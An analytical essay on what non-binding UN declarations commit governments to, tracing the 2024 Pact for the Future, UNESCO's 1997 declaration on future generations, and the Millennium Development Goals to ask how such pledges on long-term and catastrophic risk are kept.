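# What became of non-binding UN summit declarations, and what that predicts for pledges on long-term risk

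## What a UN declaration can and cannot commit governments to

A United Nations declaration, also known as an outcome document, is the text that governments adopt at the end of a UN summit or high-level meeting. A high-level meeting is a one- or two-day session of the General Assembly at which leaders or ministers discuss a single subject. A declaration binds governments politically but not legally. A government that ignores part of a declaration breaks no law unless that part repeats a duty the government already has under a treaty.

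On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, governments adopted a non-binding agreement called the Pact for the Future. They attached two further texts to it, the Global Digital Compact, which deals with technology, and a Declaration on Future Generations. The texts include pledges about people not yet born, artificial intelligence and catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that would kill or gravely harm a large share of humanity. Most of those pledges have years to run, and the fate of earlier declarations is some guide to what will become of them.

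### What the Charter allows

The General Assembly has 193 member states, each with one vote and none with a veto. Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets out the Assembly's powers. Under Article 10 the Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and "make recommendations" to members. Articles 11, 13 and 14 let it make recommendations on the principles of disarmament, on cooperation in economics, health and human rights, and on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Nothing in the chapter empowers the Assembly to make a government pass a law, spend money at home or give up a weapon. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for people who run student simulations of the organisation, says that Assembly resolutions are recommendations and that only the Security Council can adopt potentially binding resolutions.

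The Assembly does have authority over the UN itself. Article 22 lets it establish whatever "subsidiary organs" it thinks necessary for its work, without a treaty or an amendment of the Charter. Under Article 17 it also approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay their shares even if they opposed the decision. A member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote under Article 19, though the Assembly can make an exception for a state that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. The penalty does not ensure payment. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)*, eighteen states were that far behind in February 2011.

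This difference explains much of the later record. If governments promise a new UN body, the Assembly can keep the promise with one more resolution. A simple majority of the members present and voting is normally enough to create the body, and a two-thirds majority settles its budget. If governments promise to cut poverty or prepare for pandemics, 193 of them have to act separately, each with its own finance ministry, courts and elections. A few reluctant governments cannot stop the Assembly from setting up a panel, but they can easily decline to change anything at home.

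The resolution will cost money, and under Rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, quoted in the United Nations' *Action Phase*, the Assembly may not vote on such a resolution until its budget committee has had the chance to report on the expense. A subsidiary body also serves the functions of the Assembly, which are mostly to discuss and recommend. The Assembly can give the body staff, a mandate and a deadline for its report, but it cannot give it a general power to command governments, because the Assembly does not have that power itself.

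### How governments negotiate and adopt the text

For an ordinary resolution, one member state usually writes the draft and looks for co-sponsors. For a summit declaration, the Assembly first adopts a resolution on the summit's scope and procedure, and its president appoints ambassadors to facilitate the talks. *Summit of the Future* (2024), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN negotiations, describes how this worked for the Pact. In September 2022 the Assembly decided that the summit would adopt a "concise, action-oriented" document of five chapters, which governments would agree on beforehand by consensus. Ambassadors from Germany, Namibia, the Netherlands, Jamaica, Sweden and Zambia then led the negotiation of the three texts for 18 months, much of it in private. The Assembly's president released the final drafts only on the eve of the summit.

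Consensus means that governments adopt a text without a vote because none of them formally objects. It is weaker than unanimity, since a government can dislike several paragraphs, let the text pass, and explain its reservations afterwards. Governments adopt roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions by consensus, according to an undated estimate in the United Nations guide. Of the alternatives, a recorded vote shows governments' positions most clearly, because the UN publishes how each one voted as well as the totals for, against and abstaining.

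Governments prefer to adopt declarations by consensus, which a single objection can block. Every delegation therefore has something close to a veto and can agree not to object in exchange for a change of wording, as the United Nations account of the process explains. But a delegation that holds out too long may provoke a vote, lose it, and see the others withdraw the concessions they made to win its agreement. Most delegations therefore settle for a text they find acceptable.

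Officials defend adopting recommendations by consensus because they think it helps implementation. Recommendations have no legal force, they argue, so the best hope of action is to have everyone agree to the same words, and a government that lost a vote will be less inclined to act. This is plausible, but the guide in which the argument appears gives no evidence for it. Consensus could just as plausibly lead to less action, because negotiators can often win over the last few governments only by removing the number, the date or the name of whoever is supposed to do the work, which leaves a promise that requires little of anyone.

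Adoption by consensus can hide disagreement, as it did with the Pact. At the last moment Russia tabled an amendment, supported by states including Iran, North Korea and Syria. According to UN DESA's *Pact for the Future*, a news item from the UN's economic and social department, the amendment sought text opposing intervention in matters of national sovereignty and favouring the primacy of talks between governments, which would have played down the role of outside groups. Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to seven. Governments then adopted the Pact itself. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) reads "Adopted without vote" and does not mention the objections.

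### Four kinds of promise

Nearly all the promises in a declaration fall into four kinds, which differ in who has to act and how an outsider could tell whether they did.

- **To create a body.** Governments promise a council, commission, panel or fund. The Assembly can usually do this itself, and anyone can check whether the thing exists.
- **To reach a number by a date.** Governments promise a measurable change in the world, such as a fall in child deaths by a given year. Each has to act at home, and statisticians can compare the result with the target.
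- **To hold further talks.** Governments promise a meeting, a negotiation, or a report that they will then discuss. This is cheap to keep, and a government can keep it in full without agreeing to anything.
- **To honour a principle.** Governments promise to respect, promote, strengthen or take account of something. Each decides for itself what that requires, and it is rarely possible to show that a government has failed.

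A promise of further talks is sometimes a review clause, which sets when governments will meet again to check progress. The clause does not require them to have made any progress, but it gives ministers a date by which they will want something to report.

Whether governments kept a promise also involves three separate questions. *Delivery* means that the promised body, fund, report or meeting exists. *Use* means that governments or organisations change what they do because of it. *Effect* means a change in the world beyond what would have happened without the promise.

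Suppose governments end a summit on natural disasters by promising a UN panel on very large volcanic eruptions. If, two years later, the Assembly has passed the resolution and the panel has members, a small office and a first report, that counts as delivery. If four governments read the report and build up grain reserves against a year without a harvest, that counts as use, provided they would not have built the reserves without the report. If a volcano then erupts, harvests fail, and fewer people starve in those four countries than would have starved had nobody promised a panel, that difference is the pledge's effect.

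Anyone can confirm online that the report was delivered. To show that it was used, a researcher needs a link between the report and the reserves, such as a cabinet paper that cites it. To show that it had an effect, the researcher must estimate what would have happened otherwise. If the volcano stays quiet, there will be no saved lives to count even if the reserves were an excellent idea, as is normal with precautions against rare disasters. For pledges on catastrophic risk, researchers will therefore often be able to establish use but not effect.

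### What governments promised in 2024

The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) contains 56 numbered actions in the Pact alone. In the opening, heads of state and government declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". That sentence describes a problem without directly committing governments to anything. The promises on particular dangers come later, in calmer language.

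On nuclear weapons, governments recommit to total elimination and undertake to do everything possible to prevent nuclear war, but they set no timetable. On biological weapons, they agree to look for effective measures, "including possible legally binding measures", which leaves open whether there will be any. They agree to continue existing talks about lethal autonomous weapons and to keep assessing the risks of military AI. Action 54, on "complex global shocks", is the closest they come to a general plan for catastrophe. These shocks are events that severely disrupt a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population across several sectors, and an armed conflict does not count as one by itself. Governments ask the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to a stronger UN response within his existing authority.

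The Declaration on Future Generations defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". It has ten guiding principles, then thirteen pledges on subjects such as peace, education, health and new technology. Most of these pledges could equally appear in a declaration about people now alive. The more distinctive part is a list of methods, in which governments undertake to use foresight, assess the future impact of policies, and invest in preparing for "future global shocks". The declaration sets no date or minimum standard for any of these.

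In its last paragraph, governments "decide" to convene a high-level meeting to review the declaration during the General Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and "request" a report from the Secretary-General for that meeting. They also "take note of" his proposal to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, adopted as a formal decision on 7 September 2001, reiterates that both terms are neutral and "constitute neither approval nor disapproval". Governments therefore acknowledged the proposal without promising an envoy.

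The Global Digital Compact, which covers only non-military technology, is firmer on AI. In it, governments "commit to" establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, which would assess impacts, risks and opportunities, and to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the margins of existing UN meetings. They also agreed that the General Assembly's president would appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out terms of reference for the Assembly to adopt. They committed to less on funding AI skills and computing in poorer countries, asking the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options".

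| Subject | What governments undertook | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Recommit to elimination; take all possible steps to prevent war | Honour a principle |
| Biological weapons | Identify and develop measures, possibly binding | Hold further talks |
| Natural or accidental biological risks | Improve how they anticipate and prepare | Honour a principle |
| Autonomous weapons and military AI | Press on with discussions; keep assessing risks | Hold further talks |
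| Complex global shocks | Ask the Secretary-General to consider approaches | Hold further talks |
| Future generations in national policy | Use foresight, impact assessment and long-term planning | Honour a principle |
| Review of the Declaration on Future Generations | Convene a meeting in the 83rd session, with a report | Hold further talks |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Take note of the proposal | No promise |
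| Scientific panel on AI | Establish it within the UN | Create a body |
| Global dialogue on AI | Start it alongside existing meetings | Hold further talks |
| Finance for AI capacity | Ask for voluntary options | Hold further talks |
| Human oversight and transparency of AI | Promote them | Honour a principle |

Some of these could go in a neighbouring row. The AI dialogue, for example, is a series of meetings, but the Assembly has to set it up by resolution, as it would a body. The wider pattern does not depend on such cases. Across all three subjects, governments promised one new body and no numerical target with a deadline. They did include numerical targets on other subjects. Elsewhere in the Pact, rich countries repeat their old commitment to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and in the Compact governments aim for 50 per cent more data on the UN's development goals by 2030.

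Each of the three texts has a review clause. The Compact is to have its own high-level meeting during the 82nd session, in 2027–28, and leaders are to review the Pact at the start of the 83rd.

### Empty words or first steps

People who follow the UN disagree sharply about the value of such declarations. Sceptics see them as a way for leaders to appear to care. They argue that signing is easy, that governments face no penalty for neglecting what they signed, and that the need for consensus removes any demanding commitments. Governments' own statements lend support to this view. In the Pact, they concede that progress on most of the development goals they set in 2015 is too slow or has fallen below where it started. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Brazil told the summit that those goals were on course to become the UN's "biggest failure".

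The opposing view is that institutions and law often begin as words that nobody can enforce. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), from a group that advocates for the UN, credits Assembly resolutions with "political and moral clout" because every state has a say in them. An agreed text gives officials something to cite in a budget fight at home, and it spares later negotiators from starting again. American Model United Nations' *Meet the General Assembly* gives the law of the sea as an example. In 1967 Malta's ambassador urged the Assembly to deal with pollution and conflict in the oceans, and the discussions that followed led to a major treaty. The treaty came fifteen years later, in 1982. The case shows that non-binding talk can lead to law, but not how often it does, because nobody keeps a list of the speeches that led nowhere.

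The sceptic and the defender disagree about what governments would have done without the declaration. If the sceptic is right, the pledges governments kept will be ones they already intended to carry out, and the bodies they created will publish reports that few people act on. If the defender is right, some laws, budgets or treaties should trace back to a declaration and have no other obvious origin. The answer may also vary with the kind of promise. The sceptic's argument is strongest for principles, because each government judges its own compliance. It is weaker for new bodies, because a majority in the General Assembly can create one over the objections of other governments, and its staff and members then have their own reasons to keep it going.

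## UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations

On 12 November 1997, 27 years before the Summit of the Future, governments adopted a declaration on people not yet born. They adopted it in Paris at the General Conference, the regular meeting of all member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO has its own constitution, but its declarations are no more binding on member states than the UN General Assembly's. Symonides and Volodin (1999) explain in *UNESCO and Human Rights* that the General Conference can adopt a declaration by a simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, which becomes law for the states that ratify it.

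The 1997 declaration consists almost entirely of promises to honour principles, which sceptics expect to achieve the least of any kind of promise. It is also old enough that any influence it had should be visible by now.

### From rights to responsibilities

The declaration began with Jacques Cousteau, the French undersea explorer and film-maker. In 1975 he published an article, "A Bill of Rights for Future Generations", which ended with a draft declaration that three American academics had written on his initiative. According to *Los derechos humanos de las generaciones futuras* (Mac Farlane, 1998), the draft went to the UN Secretary-General in the hope that the General Assembly would approve it. It became a five-article petition to the UN, which more than four million people signed. The Cousteau Society, which he founded, dates the petition campaign to the early 1990s and reports nine million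 signatures in its *Right of future generations*. The campaigners wanted international law to recognise that future generations "have a right to an uncontaminated and undamaged Earth".

UNESCO joined the project in 1993. Its director-general, Federico Mayor, initiated a meeting of thirty experts from about twenty countries at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife in February 1994. In two days they agreed on 14 articles setting out the human rights of future generations. Some were rights that living people already had, and others were new. The last two articles made all these rights inalienable, allowed people to invoke them against any authority, and called on states to guarantee them. Agius and Busuttil (1994), in *What future for future generations?*, described the articles as a firm basis for UNESCO's work on a formal instrument on such rights.

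UNESCO's members never adopted that instrument. Agius, Busuttil and colleagues (1998), in *Future generations and international law*, recount that UNESCO substantially revised the text after comments from its Executive Board and consultations with specialists and non-governmental organisations. The new draft was about the "responsibilities" of the present generation. In July 1996 another group of experts met in Taormina, Sicily, and reviewed its terms and concepts again. Cousteau died in June 1997, less than five months before the General Conference adopted the final version.

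Whatever the board's reasons, the new wording avoided a difficulty that the UN Secretary-General later described in *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013), a report to the General Assembly. The argument is that people who do not exist cannot possess anything, including rights. If nobody holds the right, it is hard to see how anyone can have the matching duty. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a further problem. Different policies lead to different people being born, so a wasteful policy may leave no particular person worse off, because the people born under it would not otherwise have lived. One reply is that a duty does not need a matching right-holder. On that view, a government can accept that it ought to leave the Earth habitable without first settling whether the unborn have rights.

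The change weakened the text, since somebody can at least try to enforce a right in court on behalf of its holder. The declaration also lowered the standard of protection. Cousteau had claimed a right to an "undamaged" Earth, while Article 4 gives present generations a responsibility to leave one that human activity will not "irreversibly" damage. The campaigners continued their work after the declaration. In October 2001 Francine Cousteau, the society's president, visited Secretary-General Kofi Annan with five children, who read out the articles of the original bill of rights, and a French volunteer handed over another 6,000 signatures.

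### What the twelve articles ask

UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) states in its preamble that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". Article 1 makes present generations responsible for fully safeguarding the needs and interests of present and future generations. Under Article 3, they "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". Article 3 is close to a pledge to prevent human extinction, but it names no possible cause of extinction and no step governments should take against one.

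The remaining articles on substance cover most of the UN's usual concerns:

- Future generations should be free to choose their political, economic and social systems (Article 2).
- The living should use natural resources reasonably, prevent dangerous pollution, and protect biodiversity and the human genome (Articles 4 to 6).
- They should preserve cultural diversity and heritage, and may use the common heritage of humankind only if they do not compromise it irreversibly (Articles 7 and 8).
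- They should spare their successors war, provide for fair development and education, and avoid measures that would perpetuate discrimination (Articles 9 to 11).

Most of the declaration describes desirable outcomes without specifying how to reach them. The clearest exception is a paragraph of Article 5, under which present generations should consider the possible consequences of major projects for future generations before carrying them out. A planning ministry could turn that into a procedure, but it would have to decide for itself which projects count as major, how many generations to consider, and what to do if the consequences look bad.

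Article 12, on follow-up, says that states, the UN system, other organisations, companies and individuals should all "assume their full responsibilities" in promoting the declaration's ideals, in particular through education, training and information. It gives no government a task of its own, but UNESCO is to distribute the text as widely as possible and raise public awareness of it. The declaration sets no numerical target, budget, reporting duty or review date.

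Under UNESCO's constitution, member states report on what they have done about conventions and recommendations, but the provision does not mention declarations. The General Conference can ask for reports on a declaration in a separate resolution, as it did after adopting one on race and racial prejudice in 1978. According to Symonides and Volodin, it urged governments to pass laws against discrimination and tell the director-general what they had done, and it invited him to write a comprehensive report. No such resolution or report on the 1997 declaration has been found, though one may exist in UNESCO's archive.

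The same General Conference treated the human genome more seriously. It adopted a declaration on the genome on 11 November 1997, the day before the one on future generations. The preamble to UNESCO's *International Declaration on Human Genetic Data* records that the UN General Assembly endorsed the genome declaration in December 1998, and also refers to a set of guidelines. Both 1997 declarations were non-binding, so legal form cannot explain why only one got this support. A more likely explanation is that geneticists, hospitals and health ministries had an immediate use for rules on the genome, while no profession or ministry dealt with future generations as such.

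A reporting duty might not have achieved much either. All UNESCO members must report on three of its non-binding recommendations on culture. A UNESCO evaluation found that the reports took considerable staff time and money, that their data varied in quality, and that people inside and outside the organisation used them too little.

UNESCO carried out at least some of the publicity that Article 12 requested, though this was a very easy promise to keep. It reprinted the declaration in its 1999 collection of human rights texts, whose introduction lists it as one of two instruments "of particular importance" from 1997. The declaration also appears as an annex to *A Five-Year Review of Progress Made Towards Implementing the Programme of Action*, which covers the results of the 1994 population conference in Cairo.

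### A High Commissioner for the unborn

The 1997 declaration gives nobody the job of speaking for future generations. Malta had proposed such a post in 1992, when it asked governments preparing the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro to provide for a "Guardian". According to *Future generations must be heard*, published by ADPD, a Maltese green party, the guardian would have had access to any national or international forum likely to take a decision affecting future generations, and could have made submissions on their behalf. Governments left the proposal out of the Rio declaration. Malta also wanted to give the work to the UN Trusteeship Council, which was set up to supervise dependent territories and by then had almost none left.

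The idea returned before Rio+20, the UN Conference on Sustainable Development of June 2012. In March 2011 the conference's preparatory committee invited governments and outside organisations to suggest content for the outcome document. Youth organisations and a coalition called the Alliance for Future Generations led the call for a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations, and several governments supported it. Supporters pointed out that the UN already had high commissioners for refugees and for human rights. They wanted the new one to set agendas, give early warning of long-term harm, bring the public into decisions and publish reports. They also wanted national ombudspersons who would assess new laws and investigate citizens' complaints.

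Paragraph 57 of the outcome document's first draft, known as the zero draft, would have had governments "agree to further consider the establishment of" an ombudsperson or high commissioner. Campaigners already considered this inadequate. *The Mandate of a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations* (2012), by FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, called the wording "too weak" because it committed states only to consider the post.

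By June the negotiating text referred instead to a "High-Level Representative for Sustainable Development and Future Generations". Brazil, as host, then issued a new text intended to leave every delegation partly satisfied. Vincent (2012), a policy officer for the campaign group Future Justice, reported that this text had deleted the representative. In paragraph 86 of the final document, governments agreed to consider "the need for promoting intergenerational solidarity" and invited the Secretary-General to present a report on it. The Intergenerational Foundation, a British research charity, called the paragraph "watered down". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin listed the high commissioner among the outcomes many people had hoped for from the conference.

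| Stage | What governments would do about a representative |
|---|---|
| Malta's proposal, 1992 | Give an appointed guardian access to decision-making forums |
| UNESCO declaration, 1997 | Nothing |
| Rio+20 zero draft, January 2012 | Agree to consider creating an ombudsperson or high commissioner |
| Rio+20 outcome, June 2012 | Consider the need for solidarity between generations; invite a report |

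Governments got their 18-page report from the Secretary-General on time, in August 2013. To prepare for it, the UN's economic and social department had held a two-hour expert panel in May, where a UN official said it was still unclear how to define future generations' needs and rights, according to IISD (2013), a research institute that follows UN meetings. In the report, the Secretary-General observed that most references to future generations in international agreements appeared in preambles, and that no binding instrument specifically committed states to protecting them. He also argued for lower discount rates, the percentages by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. A loss a century from now counts for less than a fiftieth as much at 5.5 per cent a year as at 1.4 per cent.

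He then offered four options. The first was a much reduced high commissioner, who would have had no field staff, received only voluntary reports from governments, and advised only governments that asked. The second was a special envoy with a smaller office. The third was a recurring item on the agenda of the UN's new forum on sustainable development, and the fourth was better coordination among UN agencies through the Chief Executives Board, where their heads meet. His formal recommendation was that governments "may wish to invite" the forum to consider these arrangements in 2014.

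Coordination among agencies has produced the clearest result, and it required no new agreement among governments. In May 2023 the Chief Executives Board endorsed the United Nations' *Common Principles on Future Generations* (2023), eight principles for the UN's own staff and agencies. Governments have not created a high commissioner, and in 2024 they only took note of the proposal for an envoy.

### Forgotten or absorbed

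UN drafters continued to cite the 1997 declaration, but governments and campaigners largely forgot it. The clearest sign of this is how people described the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, calls it the first formal recognition of the interests of the unborn in an intergovernmental agreement, and quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, making a similar claim. Yet governments had already pledged to safeguard those interests in Article 1 of the 1997 text. It is more likely that few people remembered that pledge than that they meant "first" in a narrower sense, though the word could be defended because the 2024 commitment came from a summit of world leaders.

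A handful of citations support the opposing view, that the declaration gradually supplied later texts with their language. Two are in UNESCO's own declarations. The *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) includes the 1997 text in a long preambular list of earlier instruments. The *Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change* (2017) cites it more prominently, in the first line of the preamble. However, the agreements its principles name as guides for states are the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The closest wording to the 1997 text is in an article on education, which encourages states to teach people about "present generations' responsibilities to future generations", almost the title of the 1997 declaration.

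Outside UNESCO, the Secretary-General's 2013 report devotes one sentence to the declaration. The Common Principles of 2023 cite both documents as foundations, but only the report clearly influenced their wording. The report and the principles share the words "Fairness between generations is embedded in the concept of sustainable development" and, with small changes, a sentence that grounds our duty to future people in the concern and respect we owe to all humans. The principles' definition of future generations begins "all those generations that do not yet exist", and governments used the same words in their 2024 definition. The 1997 declaration does not define future generations. It shares the phrase "needs and interests" with the principles, but the phrase is too common to show that they took it from the declaration.

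Court rulings offer no better support, as none that relies on the 1997 declaration has come to light. In *Transforming the Rule of Law*, a study of environmental and climate lawsuits, Sulyok finds judges increasingly willing to protect future generations through established standards such as human rights, non-discrimination and the ban on arbitrary government. Colombia's Supreme Court ruled in *Future Generations v. The Ministry of the Environment* in 2018. University College Cork's *Case Law Database* lists the Colombian constitution and the UN climate convention as the law involved, but not the declaration, though such a list might omit a non-binding text that a judge cited only in passing.

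In 2013 the UN Secretary-General named six countries whose constitutions protect future generations and several others with an office that serves their interests, but he attributed none of these to UNESCO's declaration. Some of the offices are older than the declaration. New Zealand created its environment commissioner in 1986, Finland its parliamentary Committee for the Future in 1993, and Canada its sustainable development commissioner in 1995. The declaration could have influenced Israel, which set up a commission for future generations in 2001, and Hungary, which created a commissioner in 2008. Israel's parliament disbanded the commission in 2007, and in 2012 Hungary merged the commissioner's office into a broader one, keeping a deputy for future generations.

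Two documents from 2023 departed even from the declaration's choice to speak of responsibilities rather than rights, which did most to make it acceptable. The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations*, a statement by human rights experts, returned to La Laguna's language of rights, and the UN's Common Principles describe future generations as "rights holders".

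## The Millennium Declaration and the Millennium Development Goals

The Millennium Development Goals were eight aims for the world's poorer countries, including less poverty, fewer child deaths and primary schooling for every child. Most had a deadline of 2015, when the Sustainable Development Goals replaced them. They came out of the Millennium Declaration, which governments adopted in New York on 8 September 2000 at the end of a three-day summit. The declaration included numerical targets and a review date, both of which UNESCO's 1997 declaration lacked. Statisticians have tracked many of the targets closely enough for researchers to try to estimate the declaration's effect.

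### From declaration to list

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Millennium Declaration* (2000) has 32 paragraphs and covers nearly everything the UN does, from peacekeeping and disarmament to forests, refugees and Security Council reform. General Assembly records show that governments adopted it without a vote. Most of its promises are to "strengthen", "promote" or "intensify" something, but paragraph 19 sets specific targets for 2015. Leaders resolved to halve the proportions of people who live on less than a dollar a day, go hungry or lack safe drinking water. They also resolved to ensure that every child could finish primary school, to cut deaths of mothers by three quarters and deaths of children under five by two thirds, and to have begun reversing the spread of HIV/AIDS and malaria. In paragraph 31, they asked the Assembly to review progress regularly and the Secretary-General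 to write periodic reports.

The Assembly then asked Secretary-General Kofi Annan for a "road map" showing how governments could keep all these promises, and he delivered it a year later. The road map (United Nations, 2001) suggests next steps for each pledge in the declaration. Its lasting contribution was a four-page annex that set out eight goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators. Officials from the UN Secretariat, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had met to reconcile the declaration with an earlier list of development goals. They worked mainly from the declaration's chapter on development and poverty, and they wanted a list that was short, stable and easy to explain to the public.

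Goal 4, on child mortality, shows how the goals, targets and indicators fit together. Its single target was to cut the under-five mortality rate by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. Three indicators tracked progress: the under-five mortality rate, the infant mortality rate, and the share of one-year-olds immunised against measles. Health ministers therefore had a result to aim for and at least one programme, measles immunisation, that they could start at once.

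In the annex, the officials also measured progress from 1990, as the UN conferences of the 1990s had done, although leaders had promised to cut mortality from its "current rates", meaning those of 2000. According to the road map, 94 of every 1,000 children born worldwide died before the age of five in 1990, and 81 in 2000. A two-thirds cut from the 1990 rate would leave 31 deaths per 1,000 births, against 27 if the cut started from 2000. The change made the target easier to meet and gave governments credit for ten years of progress made before the promise.

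The UN's economic and social department took charge of global reporting, and the UN Development Programme took charge of country reports. Other agencies, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank, were to contribute to a single annual report that all of them could use. Country reports would draw on governments' own plans for reducing poverty. Annan also promised to report every year on the declaration as a whole, with a fuller account every five years. The first fuller report, United Nations (2005), appeared on schedule, before a summit that September.

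The goals were more demanding for poor countries than for rich ones. Goals 1 to 7 mostly described changes within developing countries, many of them with a number and a date. Goal 8 covered what rich countries were to do about trade, aid and debt, and none of its targets had a number or a deadline. The old promise to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid appeared only beside an indicator. Yet Annan had warned in the road map that none of the goals could be reached without "significant additional resources". When the Assembly debated the road map, one speaker asked for a companion study of the "roadblocks" that had stopped governments from keeping earlier commitments, according to a United Nations summary.

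### The money that followed

Debt relief has the clearest connection to the declaration. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had set up a programme for heavily indebted poor countries in 1996, but few countries used it at first. In 2000 leaders called on rich countries to carry out an enhanced version "without further delay" and to cancel the debts that the poor countries owed directly to other governments, if the poor countries committed to reducing poverty. *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Friedman, 2013) counts 22 countries that had benefited by the end of 2000, 18 of them in Africa. The United States and the European Union made further commitments at a 2002 conference on financing for development in Monterrey, Mexico. Leaders had promised in the declaration to make every effort to make that conference a success.

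The record on aid is more mixed. Aid had fallen in the late 1990s. Friedman finds that the dollar amount reaching developing countries began to grow faster in about 1999, the year before the summit, but that the trend in aid as a share of their national income did not change significantly. Aid grew much more in some fields than in others, and donors gave nearly five times as much for population programmes in 2009 as in 1999.

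New institutions also appeared, especially in health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which was still in preparation when Annan wrote the road map, paid out its first grants in 2003. The United States launched a large AIDS treatment programme the same year. Leaders had promised neither in the declaration, though both served its target on HIV/AIDS. The goals may have helped officials argue for the money, but the epidemic was itself a strong reason to spend it. A third institution, the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunizations, cannot be a result of the declaration because its founders launched it in early 2000, several months before the summit.

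### Targets met and missed

By the UN's count, the world met the targets on extreme poverty and drinking water several years early. It missed those on child and maternal deaths. It also missed the target on sanitation, which governments added in 2002 after the 2001 annex had listed sanitation only as an indicator.

Whether the world met a target is a poor guide to whether progress sped up after 2000. *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen 2017), a Brookings Institution study, finds that one often happened without the other.

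| Subject | Target for 2015 | Outcome | Compared with the trend of the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | Halve the share of people | Met | 471 million fewer poor people (by 2013) |
| Child deaths | Cut the rate by two thirds | Missed: down 53 per cent in developing countries | 8.8 to 17.3 million fewer deaths |
| Maternal deaths | Cut the rate by three quarters | Missed: down by a little under half | 0.4 to 0.6 million fewer deaths |
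| Drinking water | Halve the share without it | Met | 99 million fewer people with access |
| Sanitation | Halve the share without it | Missed | 19 million more people with access |

The water target was within reach at the pace of the 1990s, and the world met it even though progress slowed a little. Child deaths fell much faster than before, but not fast enough to meet the target. Despite that missed target, the goals are more likely to have made a difference to child survival than to water.

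In 2001 Annan was already reporting that poverty in East Asia was falling fast enough to meet the target. Poverty there fell slightly more slowly after 2002 than in the 1990s, so the reduction beyond the earlier trend came from elsewhere, including 225 million people in India and 150 million in Africa. These figures are rough, because only 36 countries had enough data to compare the two periods.

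### How much faster than before

McArthur and Rasmussen examined up to 154 developing countries. For each indicator, they projected each country's pace of improvement before the goals to 2015 and compared the projection with what happened. They also counted the countries that sped up and tested whether the average pace had changed. They estimate that 21.0 to 29.7 million more lives were saved than under the earlier trend, about two thirds in Africa and only a fifth in China and India. Besides the averted child and maternal deaths in the table, the total includes 8.7 million lives saved by faster progress against HIV/AIDS and 3.1 million by faster progress against tuberculosis.

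The size of the range comes mostly from a choice about child mortality, as a simplified calculation shows. In 1990 the under-five mortality rate in developing countries was 100 deaths per 1,000 births. The worldwide rate given in the road map fell from 94 to 81 during the 1990s, or about 1.5 per cent a year. At that pace the rate in developing countries would have reached 86 in 2000 and 69 in 2015. The actual rate in 2015 was 47, which is 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 births than the trend implied.

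If the decline had already quickened to 2.5 per cent a year by the end of the 1990s, continuing that trend would have brought the child mortality rate from 86 in 2000 to 59 in 2015. The gap then shrinks from 22 to 12, so nearly half of the apparent gain disappears, even though the number of children who died is unchanged.

McArthur and Rasmussen found much the same with the full data. They estimated that faster progress saved 17.3 million children when measured against a baseline of 1990 to 2000, but 8.8 million against a baseline of 1996 to 2001. Progress had been unusually slow in the early 1990s, after the end of the Cold War, so including those years in the baseline makes the later improvement look larger. If that slowdown was temporary, some recovery would have come without any goals, and the lower figure is fairer. Even the lower figure assumes that progress would otherwise have continued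 at its late-1990s pace for 14 more years, which nobody can check.

The data are uncertain too. In 2010 the UN put the developing-country rate for 2009 at 66 deaths per 1,000 births. By 2015 it had lowered that figure to 58, a revision of eight, which is large compared with a gap of 12.

Another weakness of the AIDS estimate is its baseline for treatment, which the study sets at 2000 to 2002 because reliable country figures do not exist for the 1990s. The drug combinations that made HIV a manageable disease had become standard care only in 1997, and poor countries had barely begun to receive them, so almost any later expansion would look like a break with the trend. The treatment almost certainly saved millions of people, but the comparison cannot show whether it expanded because of the goals, cheaper drugs or alarm about the epidemic.

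The study does not test for causation. McArthur discloses that from 2002 he managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised Annan on how to achieve the goals. A peer-reviewed version, *Change of pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2018), followed. Newer data changed the results slightly, according to Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*.

### When the acceleration began

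Friedman, who was at Columbia University, asked the narrower question of which year progress changed speed. He fitted a trend with one possible break to each of 19 of the goals' indicators for 1990 to 2010. He tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the break and kept the one that matched the data best. He reasoned that the goals could not have caused any acceleration that began in 2000 or earlier.

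Across all developing countries, progress sped up on seven of the 19 indicators, but after 2000 on only one, the burden of debt payments. That change came in 2001, or in 2002 for the poorest countries, and Friedman suggests that the Monterrey commitments may explain it. Under-five mortality began to fall faster in 2000 across all developing countries and in 1997 in the poorest group. The pace of progress did not change on ten indicators. When Friedman excluded a few countries with an outsized influence on the results, the remaining data showed that progress on water and sanitation had slowed.

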